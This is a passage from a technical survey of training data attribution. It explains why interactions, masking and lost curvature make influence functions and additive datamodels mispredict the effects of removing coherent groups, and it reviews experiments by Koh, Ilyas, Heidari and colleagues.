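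Heidari and colleagues directly measured interactions in accuracy in a small experiment on modular arithmetic. They sorted the training expressions by number of operators, from two to five, and split each kind randomly in half, giving eight groups. They trained a model on each of the 256 possible combinations of groups and tested it throughout training. On expressions with five operators, interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance in accuracy during training and about 22% at the end.

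The two halves of the five-operator data also went from being complementary, around the time the models learned to solve these expressions, to being redundant by the end of training. Plausibly, neither half was enough to learn the task early on, but later either half nearly was. The length of training can therefore reverse the sign of the interaction between the same documents.

### Datamodels with interaction terms

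A datamodel can include interactions if there is a compact way to represent them. Adding all pairwise terms is feasible for a few dozen groups of documents, but if any one of ten documents is enough, the expansion contains terms for every combination up to all ten. The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues use products instead. In the simpler of their two versions, the prediction for d groups is a sum of R products, each with one factor per group:

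$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j)$$

The numbers α and β come from fitting the formula to retrained models. If a query needs all ten documents, the output is the single product z₁z₂⋯z₁₀. If any one document is enough, the output is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)⋯(1 − z₁₀), which takes two products. Both functions have tenth-order interactions, but the datamodel represents them with only 2dR numbers. The other version, called a tensor train, replaces the separate products with a chain of small matrices.

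In the appendix on what LDS measures, Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2, and also on group 3 or 4. All four groups have the same role, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4, and the scores of any two groups add up to 1/2. But a model trained on groups 1 and 3 succeeds, while one trained on groups 1 and 2 fails. Four of the six possible pairs are enough for the model to succeed. LDS on these pairs is undefined, even for a perfect datamodel, because all six sums are equal and a rank correlation requires variation.

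In this example, the additive prediction is also wrong for targeted removal. Deleting groups 1 and 2 from the full set removes all the data of one necessary kind, so the model fails. Deleting groups 1 and 3 leaves one group of each kind, so the model still succeeds. The additive prediction is a drop of 1/2 in both cases, but the true drops are 1 and 0.

Heidari and colleagues tested this kind of structure with small transformers trained from scratch to carry out chains of three additions, such as 2 + 4 + 7 + 3, with each step written as a named relation. The training data included 24 optional groups. Two of the relations in each chain came only from optional groups, and three interchangeable groups taught each of these relations. The output was the log-probability of the correct final answer. Heidari and colleagues fitted several datamodels to random subsets, then tested them on 256 new random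 subsets and on 20 joint removals, each of which deleted all three groups that taught one relation.

In the table, always predicting the average would give an error of 1 on random subsets. The error on joint removals is the root mean squared error in the predicted change, measured in natural log-probability.

| Datamodel | Random subsets, 256 runs | Random subsets, 1,024 runs | Joint removals, 256 runs | Joint removals, 1,024 runs |
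|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| All pairs | 0.63 | 0.35 | 2.67 | 2.13 |
| Selected terms, up to triples | 0.86 | 0.27 | 3.78 | 6.29 |
| Tensor train | 0.47 | 0.07 | 2.61 | 1.40 |

With more training runs, every datamodel improved on random subsets, but the linear one and the one with selected terms got worse at predicting joint removals. At 1,024 runs, the datamodel with selected terms beat the one with all pairs on random subsets, but its error on joint removals was three times as large. Someone who chose between these two by their performance on random subsets would pick the worse one for planning a deletion.

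A likely reason is that random subsets contain about 12 of the 24 groups, while a joint removal leaves 21. All three groups in a given triple appear together in only one in eight random subsets, but in most of the sets left after a joint removal, so small errors in many triple terms can add up.

The tensor train did best, but its error of 1.40 still means it was wrong about the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about four, compared with about 15 for the linear datamodel. The experiment also favoured the datamodels much more than a real corpus would. A random subset had a 1 in 8 chance of lacking all three groups for a given relation, so the datamodels had many examples of what happens without it. They would have no such examples for a topic spread over a thousand separately sampled documents.

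The gain was smaller on a task with more realistic data. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on documents that associated people with sports and types of music. They used 88 different combinations of ten optional document groups. On combinations left out of the fit, the linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in the model's log-probabilities, and a single tensor network datamodel explained 66.8%. Adding pairwise terms to the linear datamodel didn't help, as it then explained 56.5%. This is fair evidence that interactions matter in fine-tuning a real language model, but also that a plain sum can capture more than half of the variation. The test used held-out combinations rather than deliberate removals, and on other tasks older kinds of nonlinear datamodel sometimes did better.

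LDS would have been a poor way to choose among these datamodels because it evaluates only sums of scores. On a related task with 12 groups, the tensor train's direct forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the retrained outputs, and none of the other seven datamodels exceeded 0.05. However, all eight had an LDS between 0.02 and 0.04.

### Masking

Interactions also make it hard to find the documents that matter most. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how to find the k training examples whose joint removal changes an output the most. Trying every set is infeasible, so the usual shortcut is to score each example and take the top k. They proved that this greedy selection can fail even in linear regression, where there are exact formulas for the effects of removals.

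In linear regression, the leverage h of an example measures how much the fitted value at that example depends on its own observed value. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for examples far from the rest of the data. The true effect of removing one example is the influence function's estimate divided by 1 − h. The influence function therefore underestimates the effect of every example, especially those with high leverage. As a result, the example it ranks first may not be the most influential one.

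Correcting each score for leverage makes the single effects exact, but greedy selection can still fail. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, the effect of removing all of them, relative to the effect of removing one, is:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If ten copies have a leverage of 0.09 each, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one, whereas adding up the single effects would give 10 times. The fitted line barely moves as long as nine copies remain. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It makes a cluster of similar examples, such as a topic in a training corpus, look unimportant when each example is scored separately.

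Conversely, removing either of two examples alone can raise the output, while removing both has less effect than removing just one. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation, and greedy selection would still choose both examples.

An adaptive version of the method removes the top example, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. This can solve the problem of cancellation, because the new scores measure each remaining example's effect once the earlier ones are gone. Hu and colleagues proved that it finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the example with the largest single effect. In experiments with a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, the adaptive version found more influential sets on average at every size they tested, up to 100 examples. But it can't solve the problem of amplification in general, because it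 never changes its first choice.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates this with a regression on five points. The point with the largest single effect, A, isn't among the three points whose joint removal changes the slope most. Removing any one of those three changes the slope less than removing A does, because the other two keep the line in place. Their influence is masked, meaning it appears only after other points are removed. A greedy search selects A first, so it can never reach the best set of three.

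For a regression with one variable of interest, the exact change in the slope when a set S is removed has a simple form. With xᵢ for the adjusted value of that variable and rᵢ for the error of the full fit at point i, it is:

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

The numerator is a sum over the removed points, like an additive prediction. The denominator is the curvature that the remaining points contribute to the loss. It shrinks with every removal, so the effect of removing another point depends on which points are already gone.

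Konrad and Kuschnig used this formula to find the most influential sets exactly. Their algorithm gives each point the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², where η is the value placed on reducing the denominator. It takes the k points with the highest scores, sets η to the effect of removing them and repeats until the set stops changing, usually after about three rounds. They compared these guaranteed exact answers with greedy selection on seven randomised trials of small loans. Greedy selection often came close to the largest possible effect but chose different observations. When the goal was to move the Mongolian trial's estimate in one particular direction, however, a single early choice kept greedy selection well below the maximum for larger sets. An estimate of how much a deletion could matter may therefore be roughly right even when the list of examples responsible is wrong. The algorithm doesn't extend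 directly to neural networks, whose removal effects generally lack this form.

Heidari and colleagues' 12-group task is an example of complete masking in a neural network. Two interchangeable groups taught each necessary relation, so removing any one group from the full set changed nothing and every leave-one-out score was exactly zero. A group that teaches a necessary relation therefore gets the same score as one that is irrelevant to the query.

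Results like these led Hu and colleagues to ask whether a higher LDS indicates a better attribution method or merely one that fits the additive assumption more closely. The question is serious because they prove that this assumption can fail badly in a very simple model, but they didn't test whether LDS ranks actual attribution methods in the wrong order.

The same problem affects decisions about which data to keep. In *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that choosing the k examples with the highest Shapley values can capture as little as about 1/k of the achievable value. Their construction has several groups of exact duplicates, with one group slightly more valuable than the others, so every member of that group outranks every example outside it. With k = 10, the method would choose ten copies of the same example,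 worth 1 in total, when ten different examples would be worth almost 10. Leave-one-out scores also fail, because every example has a duplicate, which makes every score zero. The proof assumes that the exact value of every possible subset is known, so the problem comes entirely from reducing the data to one score per example.

Patel and colleagues recover a guarantee for both kinds of score by limiting redundancy, so that each example keeps a minimum share of its stand-alone value when all the others are present. They recommend removing duplicates before scoring. Complementarity is harder to handle. When a classifier has too little data to locate the boundary between two classes, two examples on opposite sides of it can be worth far more together than separately, and in such cases even adaptive selection can fail.

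They also proved that, for linear classifiers, strong complementarity becomes rare once the training set covers the relevant range of inputs, because new examples then only refine an existing boundary. A large and varied corpus may therefore be mostly redundant. But the proof applies to examples added after that coverage exists, and removing a whole topic can remove the coverage.

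## Why does a coherent group move a model further than a random group of the same size?

Removing a coherent group, whose members share a topic, source or feature, usually changes a model more than removing the same number of random examples, for two reasons. First, the members of a coherent group push the model's parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while those of random examples largely cancel out. Second, a coherent group may contain most of the data that constrain certain parameters. Once the group is removed, the few remaining examples can move those parameters a long way. Influence functions account for the first effect but not the second.

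### A straight-line forecast

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the total loss. The gradient of an example's loss gives the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small change to the parameters could lower the total loss. Removing a group upsets this balance, so retraining moves the parameters until the gradients of the remaining examples add up to zero again.

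How far the parameters move depends on the Hessian, which describes how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, a small movement restores the balance. Where it is low, the parameters have to move a long way. The influence function therefore takes the total push from the removed group S, divides it by the curvature, and converts the resulting movement into a change in the model's output:

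$$\Delta_{\text{IF}}(S)=\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$$

Here f is the output on the query, ∇f is its gradient, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian of the total loss. ∇f, gᵢ and H are all computed on the model trained on the full dataset. The estimate is additive because it depends on the group only through a sum over its members. Each term is the estimated change from removing one example, which is that example's attribution score with the sign reversed.

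In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) describe removing a group as gradually lowering its training weight from 1 to 0. The influence function measures how fast the output changes at the start, when every example has full weight, and the estimate is calculated as if that rate stayed constant until the weight reached 0.

### A model with one parameter

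A made-up example shows how badly this can go wrong. A corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are on chemistry. The word "bond" appears in 950 of the chemistry documents and in 50 others. A model has a single parameter, β, its estimate of how likely "bond" is to mean a chemical bond rather than a financial one. The label is 1 for chemical and 0 for financial. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets β to the average label.

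All 950 chemistry documents have the label 1, and so do 10 of the 50 others, so β is 0.96. Deleting the chemistry documents leaves 50 documents with the word, 10 of them with the label 1, so retraining gives a β of 0.20, a drop of 0.76.

The influence function predicts a drop of 0.038. The full model's error on each chemistry document is 0.04, so the 950 documents together exert a push of 38. The influence function divides that push by the total curvature, which is 1,000 because each of the 1,000 documents with the word contributes 1. But after the removal, only 50 of those documents remain, so the curvature is 50 and the drop is 38/50, or 0.76.

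A random group of 1,000 documents would contain about 10 with the word. In the table, "typical" means one standard deviation.

| | Chemistry documents | Typical random group |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed documents with "bond" | 950 | 10 |
| Total push | 38 | 0.62 |
| Predicted change in β | 0.038 | 0.00062 |
| Actual change in β | 0.76 | 0.00062 |
| Actual change ÷ predicted change | 20 | 1.01 |

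Removing the topic changes β about 1,200 times as much as removing a typical random group. The influence function captures the factor of about 62 that comes from the larger push, but misses the further factor of about 20 that comes from the lost curvature.

Halving the weight of the chemistry documents lowers β by 0.036, and cutting it to a tenth lowers β by 0.24. Removing the last tenth of the weight accounts for more than two thirds of the total drop in β.

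### Recomputing the curvature

Koh and colleagues study this error with the one-step Newton approximation. It uses the same push as the influence function but recomputes the Hessian after the removal. If H_S is the part of the Hessian that comes from the removed group, and the output is linear in the parameters, the estimate is:

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}(S)=\nabla f^{\top}(H-H_S)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$$

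This is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the example. It is rarely practical for large models because every new group requires inverting a new matrix. It is also no longer additive because the matrix depends on the whole group.

The formula shows how random and coherent groups differ. To keep the algebra simple, ignore regularisation, the penalty that many training procedures place on large parameters. If each direction in parameter space depends on many examples, a random group with removed fraction r takes away about r of the curvature in every direction. H_S is then roughly rH, and:

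$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}(S)\approx\frac{\Delta_{\text{IF}}(S)}{1-r}$$

All random groups of the same size have the same factor, so it doesn't change their order or the LDS.

A coherent group may hold a much larger share, s, of the curvature in the direction that matters for the query. In that direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}(S)\approx\frac{\Delta_{\text{IF}}(S)}{1-s}$$

A random group that makes up 1% of the corpus therefore has a factor of about 1.01, while a coherent group of the same size with 95% of the relevant curvature has a factor of 20. Konrad and Kuschnig's formula for a single regression coefficient has the same form, with s as the removed points' share of the sum of squares in the denominator.

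They also prove that, under some stability conditions, additive estimates become accurate as the dataset grows if the number of removed points stays fixed. The effect of removing the points approaches the sum of their individual effects as their share of the curvature shrinks towards zero. But a topic that grows with the corpus can keep its share of the curvature.

The part of the argument about random groups is well supported. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analysed logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on data with Gaussian features. They proved that two corrections bring additive estimates close to the accuracy of the Newton approximation for random removals. The first adjusts each example's score for its own curvature. The second multiplies the sum by n/(n − k), which is the factor 1/(1 − r), where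 n is the number of training examples and k the number removed. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, estimates with both corrections were much closer to the results of retraining than those without the second, especially for larger removals.

They also compared random groups with the worst possible group of the same size. With d features, and up to logarithmic factors, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton approximation is:

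$$\text{random: }\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}\qquad\qquad\text{worst: }\frac{k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

When k is much larger than d², the gap for the worst group is larger by a factor of about √(k/d), or ten for 1,000 examples and 10 features. This probably understates the problem for real topics, because Gaussian data have no topics. The most extreme 1% of Gaussian examples along any direction account for only about 8% of the curvature in that direction, which gives a factor of 1.09. A topic with its own vocabulary could account for nearly all the curvature in some directions.

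### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

A real model has many parameters, and a group may hold a large share of the curvature in some directions and a small one in others. One can choose the directions so that each contributes separately to the result. If cⱼ is the contribution of direction j to the influence estimate, and sⱼ is the group's share of the curvature there, then:

$$\Delta_{\text{IF}}=\sum_j c_j,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\sum_j\frac{c_j}{1-s_j}$$

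Suppose there are two directions, with contributions of 2 and −1, and the group supplies 1% of the curvature in the first and 90% in the second. The influence estimate is 1. The Newton approximation is 2/0.99 − 1/0.1, or about −8. The influence function gets the sign wrong because it gives too little weight to the second direction, where the group supplies most of the curvature.

Koh and colleagues constructed a dataset in which this happens. It has 120 points in 60 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. For every pair of points, they calculated the parameter change predicted by the influence function and by the Newton approximation, and kept the 120 pairs whose two predicted changes differed most in direction. They then solved for a test point that made the two predictions as close to uncorrelated as possible. For some pairs, the predictions have opposite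 signs. This proves that such failures can happen, but not that they are common, because Koh and colleagues chose both the groups and the test point to produce them.

Their second counterexample involves no change of direction. When a group consists of c identical copies of one example, the Newton approximation for a linear classifier is the influence estimate divided by 1 − ch, where h is each copy's share of the curvature in its own direction. The group's share is therefore s = ch. In the earlier illustration of amplification, which had ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, s is 0.9, so the influence function underestimates the effect of removing all ten by a factor of ten. It always gets the sign right in this case, but the factor differs between examples, which is enough to rank them in the wrong order.

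To show this, Koh and colleagues placed repeated points on two perpendicular axes, so that removing copies on one axis would not affect the curvature along the other. They adjusted the distances to make the factor large on one axis and small on the other. The plot of estimates against Newton approximations then splits into two lines, and a group on one line can have a smaller estimate but a larger effect than a group on the other.

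Something similar happens in real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 images with 2,048 features each. They removed groups of up to 5% of the images, some random and some chosen by clustering or by a shared feature. The relationship between the influence function's estimate and the actual effect depended on how the group was chosen, so the estimates ranked some groups in the wrong order. A test using only random groups would not show this, because each group contains a similar mix of examples and so its estimate is off by a similar factor.

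The contributions cⱼ cannot cancel one another when the output is the loss on the removed examples themselves. The gradient of that loss is the same as the group's total push, so every contribution is a square. Koh and colleagues proved that the influence function then underestimates the effect, apart from small third-order terms. When a topic is removed, the forecast loss on the deleted texts is therefore roughly a lower bound on the true loss. The proof gives much less information about how far above that bound the true loss might be.

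Regularisation limits the error because the penalty adds curvature that remains when the data are removed. In the "bond" example, a penalty with a curvature of 50 would lower the factor from 20 to 1,050/100, or 10.5. For identical copies in general, the factor is at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, λ was small relative to σ, so this limit allows very large errors, but the estimates were much better than it guarantees.

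### Can a correction fix the estimate?

Multiplying every estimate by 1/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of the corpus removed, works for random groups. For a coherent group that makes up 1% of the corpus, this raises the estimate by about 1%, but the estimate may need to be 20 times larger.

Another option is to correct each example's score for its own leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do. For linear models this takes little computation, and the corrected scores can still be summed. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the leverages average at most 2,048/9,600, or 0.21, so even a single image can contribute a good deal of curvature. The corrected estimates closely matched retraining in that experiment and on most of the other datasets, even for the clustered groups. This is fair evidence that much of the error in high-dimensional models comes from single examples rather than from overlap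 between them.

But the guarantee for this method requires that the removed examples share little curvature, and documents on the same topic may share a lot. With the ten identical copies, the correction multiplies the estimate by 1/0.91, or 1.1, instead of 10. In the "bond" example, each document holds a thousandth of the curvature, so the correction raises the estimate of the topic's effect by only about 0.1%.

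One could also add higher-order terms to the influence function. Hu and colleagues show that for linear regression, the exact effect of removing a group is an infinite series whose first term is the influence estimate. In a single direction, it is the geometric series:

$$\frac{1}{1-s}=1+s+s^2+s^3+\cdots$$

An approximation of order m keeps the first m terms. When s is 0.01, the first term alone gives 99% of the effect. When s is 0.95, the first two terms give just under 10%, and it takes 45 terms to reach 90%. Each later term represents interactions among more members of the group. A second-order influence function would therefore help with moderately coherent groups but would still miss most of the effect when almost all of the relevant data is removed.

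### Beyond squared error

The factor 1/(1 − s) is exact only for quadratic losses. With other losses, the curvature contributed by the remaining examples changes as the parameters move. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it is low when the model is confident.

Suppose the "bond" model used logistic regression instead, with β as the log-odds that the word has its chemical meaning. Removing the chemistry documents lowers the probability of that meaning from 0.96 to 0.20 and β from 3.18 to −1.39, a drop of 4.56 in β. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.99, too small by a factor of 4.6. The Newton approximation predicts 19.8, too large by a factor of 4.3, because the curvature of each of the 50 remaining documents rises from 0.038 to 0.16 as the model becomes less confident, which slows the movement. A large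 s is therefore a sign that the influence estimate may be far too small, but it does not always give the size of the error.

Koh and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Newton approximation. The bound grows with the square of the number of removed examples and the inverse cube of the penalized loss's lowest curvature in any direction. In their experiments with logistic regression, the approximation was much more accurate than the bound guarantees, although less so on a dataset of diabetes patients. Their largest groups made up 25% of the training data.

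All of these results assume a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, if the loss is well behaved near the Newton approximation, there is a local minimum nearby. They don't prove that retraining would reach it, and retraining might reach a different minimum, especially if the removed documents would have shaped the early part of training. The convex theory is still somewhat relevant to neural networks because some attribution methods borrow from it. TRAK, for instance, replaces the network with a related logistic regression and calculates influence for that.

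### Exact influence in neural networks

Most influence-function methods for neural networks introduce error both by approximating the influence function and by extrapolating linearly from it. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, removes the first source of error, so its remaining errors show how accurate the linear extrapolation is.

MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation that turns the examples' weights into an output. It doesn't use the Hessian or assume that training has reached a minimum. Starting from the output on the query, it works backwards through the training steps, using the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the output through each step's update. Adding up these effects gives the exact influence of every training example. For one query, this takes about three to five times as much compute as training the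 model.

The method requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard procedures don't have this property, so Ilyas and Engstrom use modified ones. As a workaround, they also suggest training the model for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then don't cover the effects of the data used in those steps.

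MAGIC's LDS was nearly perfect when 1% of the examples were removed at random. It fell as the removed fraction rose towards 20%, but stayed well above the other methods' scores. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the fall to curvature in the relation between the examples' weights and the output. They describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors, because any linear approximation becomes less accurate further from the full dataset.

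*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reports more detailed results for the exact influence function. Each LDS in the table is an average over ten runs for CIFAR-10 and four for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each run used 500 queries and 300 retrained models.

| Model and data | Random 1% removed | Random 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
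| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The rank correlation on CIFAR-10 falls more than we would expect from the simple theory of random groups. A factor of 1/(1 − r) shared by all the groups can't lower a rank correlation, so random groups of the same size must differ in how far their effects depart from the linear prediction. If predictions and outputs are roughly Gaussian, the linear prediction explains about 84% of the variance at 1% and 63% at 5%. The training seed is fixed, so seed noise can't account for the remaining variance.

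The language model shows no such fall. One likely reason is that the experiment covers only fine-tuning. Every run starts from the same pretrained model, and removing 5% of the 2,048 fine-tuning passages takes out about 100. The model may respond almost linearly to changes this small. The result supports using exact influence for small random changes to a fine-tuning set. It is much weaker evidence about removing a topic from pretraining, when the model learns most of what it knows about the topic.

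The same paper shows that if the effects of removals are exactly linear, the correlation between forecast and true effects over random subsets equals the correlation between the method's scores and the exact influences over the training examples. This holds for Pearson's correlation, not Spearman's. For small removals, a high LDS then means that the scores closely follow the slopes at the full dataset, but it doesn't measure how those slopes change when most of the data in one direction disappear.

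Even an exact first-order method has therefore been shown to work only for removals that stay close to the full dataset, and the number of deleted documents is a poor measure of that closeness.

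## Do attribution scores ever predict deliberate removals?

Attribution scores have accurately predicted the effects of many deliberate removals, including some that took out a fifth or a quarter of the training data. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2022 and come from linear models and image classifiers. Most of these removals left many similar examples in the training data. The scores were much less accurate in a newer experiment that deleted whole classes of images.

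### Groups in linear models

Koh and colleagues tried to choose groups of training examples that would make influence functions as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits), ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group.

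Koh and colleagues built 500 of the groups without reference to any query. Some contained examples with similar values of one feature, some came from clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients, and others were random draws from one class or from the whole dataset. They used the scores to build the other 1,200. For each of six test examples, they assembled 100 groups with high positive influence on the model's loss and 100 with high negative influence.

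The predicted and actual effects had Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 for the model's prediction on a test example, its loss on that example and its total loss on the removed examples. The predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small, because influence functions ignore the curvature lost with the removed examples.

These correlations are not comparable with LDS, because they pool groups whose sizes differ by a factor of up to 100, while LDS compares subsets of equal size. Bigger removals tend to have bigger effects, so a method can get a high pooled correlation without knowing which examples matter. In this made-up example, a method orders both groups of each size the wrong way round:

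| Group size | Predicted effects | Actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 100 | 20, 10 | 10, 20 |
| 1,000 | 200, 100 | 100, 200 |

The rank correlation is −1 among groups of the same size, but 0.83 across all six groups. Size probably explains part of Koh and colleagues' result, especially for the total loss on the removed examples, which tends to grow with the number of examples removed. It can't explain all of the result, because the scores predicted that removing some groups would raise the test loss and that removing others of the same size would lower it.

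Koh and colleagues also tested two kinds of naturally occurring group. The labels in the chemical and disease data came from 28 labelling functions, simple rules that label some sentences and skip the rest. Influence functions ranked the effects of removing each rule's examples almost perfectly, with a reported correlation of 1. This was a fairly easy test because each rule gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing its examples shifts the balance between the classes, and the size of a rule's influence closely followed the number of sentences it labelled.

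The other natural groups came from MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. About 380 crowdworkers wrote the second sentences. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. This evidence is more convincing because the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. However, the model was weak. It was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors that chose the correct one of three labels 50.4% of the time.

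Few of these removals took out everything of one kind. Koh and colleagues built each clustered group by drawing examples at random from a cluster at least as large as the group, so much of the cluster could remain in the training set. They drew the high-influence groups from a pool of top-scored examples at least one and a half times as large, which left at least a third of the pool. If several labelling rules covered the same sentence, the dataset contained one copy per rule, so removing one rule's examples left the other copies in place. The crowdworkers all wrote for the same few genres, so removing one worker's examples left similar examples from hundreds of others.

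Koh and colleagues left open why the correlations on real data were so much higher than their theory guarantees. One plausible reason is that enough similar examples remained after each removal to keep the curvature of the loss from dropping sharply in any direction that affected the results.

### Datamodels and chosen removals

Ilyas and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that scores fitted to random subsets can predict the effects of deliberate removals from a neural network's training data. They fitted linear datamodels to image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 and on random three-quarters of Functional Map of the World, a collection of 21,404 satellite images sorted by land use. They then used the datamodels to predict the effects of removals chosen for particular test images.

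For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues chose the training images to remove in five ways. Two used the datamodel, taking the images with the highest or the lowest weights. The other three took the images ranked highest by an influence function, by TracIn (which adds up how much each example's training updates changed the loss on the test image), or by how similarly the network represented them to the test image. The CIFAR-10 removals ranged from 10 to 1,280 images, or 0.02% to 2.6% of the training set. For each removal, the researchers retrained 10 or 20 models to average out the training noise.

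The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. The Pearson correlations were 0.96 and 0.90, so the relationship was nearly linear. These figures pool removals of different sizes, but the correlations were even higher within each way of choosing the images, and plots for individual test images were also nearly linear. Three of the five ways didn't use the datamodel, so the result doesn't depend on testing the datamodel only on images it selected.

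Ilyas and colleagues also used the datamodels to estimate each test image's "data support", the smallest set of training images whose removal makes classifiers misclassify the test image on average.

1. Remove the 10 training images with the highest datamodel weights for the test image, then the top 20, the top 40, and so on up to 1,280.
2. Retrain 20 models after each removal and average their margins on the test image.
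3. Interpolate between these results to find the number of removed images at which the margin reaches zero.
4. Remove that many images, retrain again and check whether the models now get the test image wrong.

The check succeeded for only 67% of the 300 test images. Removing 20% more training images in each case raised this to 92%, so Ilyas and colleagues report the larger removal counts. By this estimate, about half of the test images can each be flipped by removing 250 or fewer chosen training images, at most 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 is enough, whereas the best alternative way of choosing them required more than 600.

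A shortcut also estimated the size of the necessary removal without further retraining. It adds up the datamodel weights, starting with the largest, until the sum exceeds the test image's margin, and counts the images used. These counts correlated strongly with the estimates from retraining. A sum of scores can therefore roughly predict how large a deliberate removal has to be, which goes well beyond what LDS tests.

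The data-support result also suggests why summing scores works so well here. When removing 250 images flips a prediction, at least 4,750 of the 5,000 images of the correct class remain, but they are evidently poor substitutes for the few that closely resemble the test image. If a fact were repeated in thousands of documents, the documents left after a similar removal would be better substitutes for those removed.

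To find the limits of their method, Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 10,240 of the images with the highest weights, about 20% of the training set. The predictions explained less of the variation, but the correlation stayed high. This is the most serious challenge to the sceptical view, since 10,240 images are more than twice as many as a class contains. The removals may have included most of the test image's class, although Ilyas and colleagues chose images by weight rather than by class.

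They also removed up to 2,560 images with a weight of zero, and the margin hardly changed, as predicted. But they chose these images at random from all the zero-weight images, so they would almost never have removed a whole group of interchangeable images, whose weights can also be near zero.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues came closer to removing a shared feature. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the datamodel weights vary. Each direction picks out training images that affect the same set of predictions. They removed the images at one end of a direction and measured the effect on the test images most closely aligned with it. The datamodels predicted these effects well too, and the average margin over the whole test set barely changed. So the datamodels also predicted the effects of removing groups that weren't chosen for a single test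 image, though the datamodel weights still determined the groups.

This approach is hard to use for language models mainly because fitting the datamodels requires training so many models. The results show that a good linear forecast exists for many removals from an image dataset, but they don't show that a method that needs less compute would find it.

### Removing the top-scored examples

Many papers use a simpler test alongside LDS. Researchers delete the k training examples that a method scores highest for a query, retrain, and measure how much the output changes. The method whose deletions cause the biggest change ranks highest. Like LDS, the test ignores the scale of the scores, so it measures how well a method finds influential examples but not how well it predicts the size of their effect.

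*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses both tests to evaluate a method called Source. Source divides the training run into a few segments and estimates how a change in a training example's weight would carry through them. Unlike a standard influence function, it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. For the removal test, the researchers took 100 test examples that the model classified correctly when trained on the full training set. For each one, they deleted the k highest-scoring training examples, retrained the model and checked whether it now got that test example wrong, then counted the errors across all 100.

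With scores averaged over ten trained models, Source had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. In the removal test, it came first on all four tasks tried, including CIFAR-10. The two tests agreed on the winner for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, and for RTE, in which the language model BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another. The tests can disagree because LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, while the removal test depends only on which examples score highest.

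In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues ran a similar comparison on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They compared TRAK with two measures of image similarity, one based on pixels and the other on the internal representations of a separate network called CLIP. They computed LDS on 100 random halves of the training data. For the removal test, they took 50 generated images, deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each, and measured how much the distribution of generated images changed.

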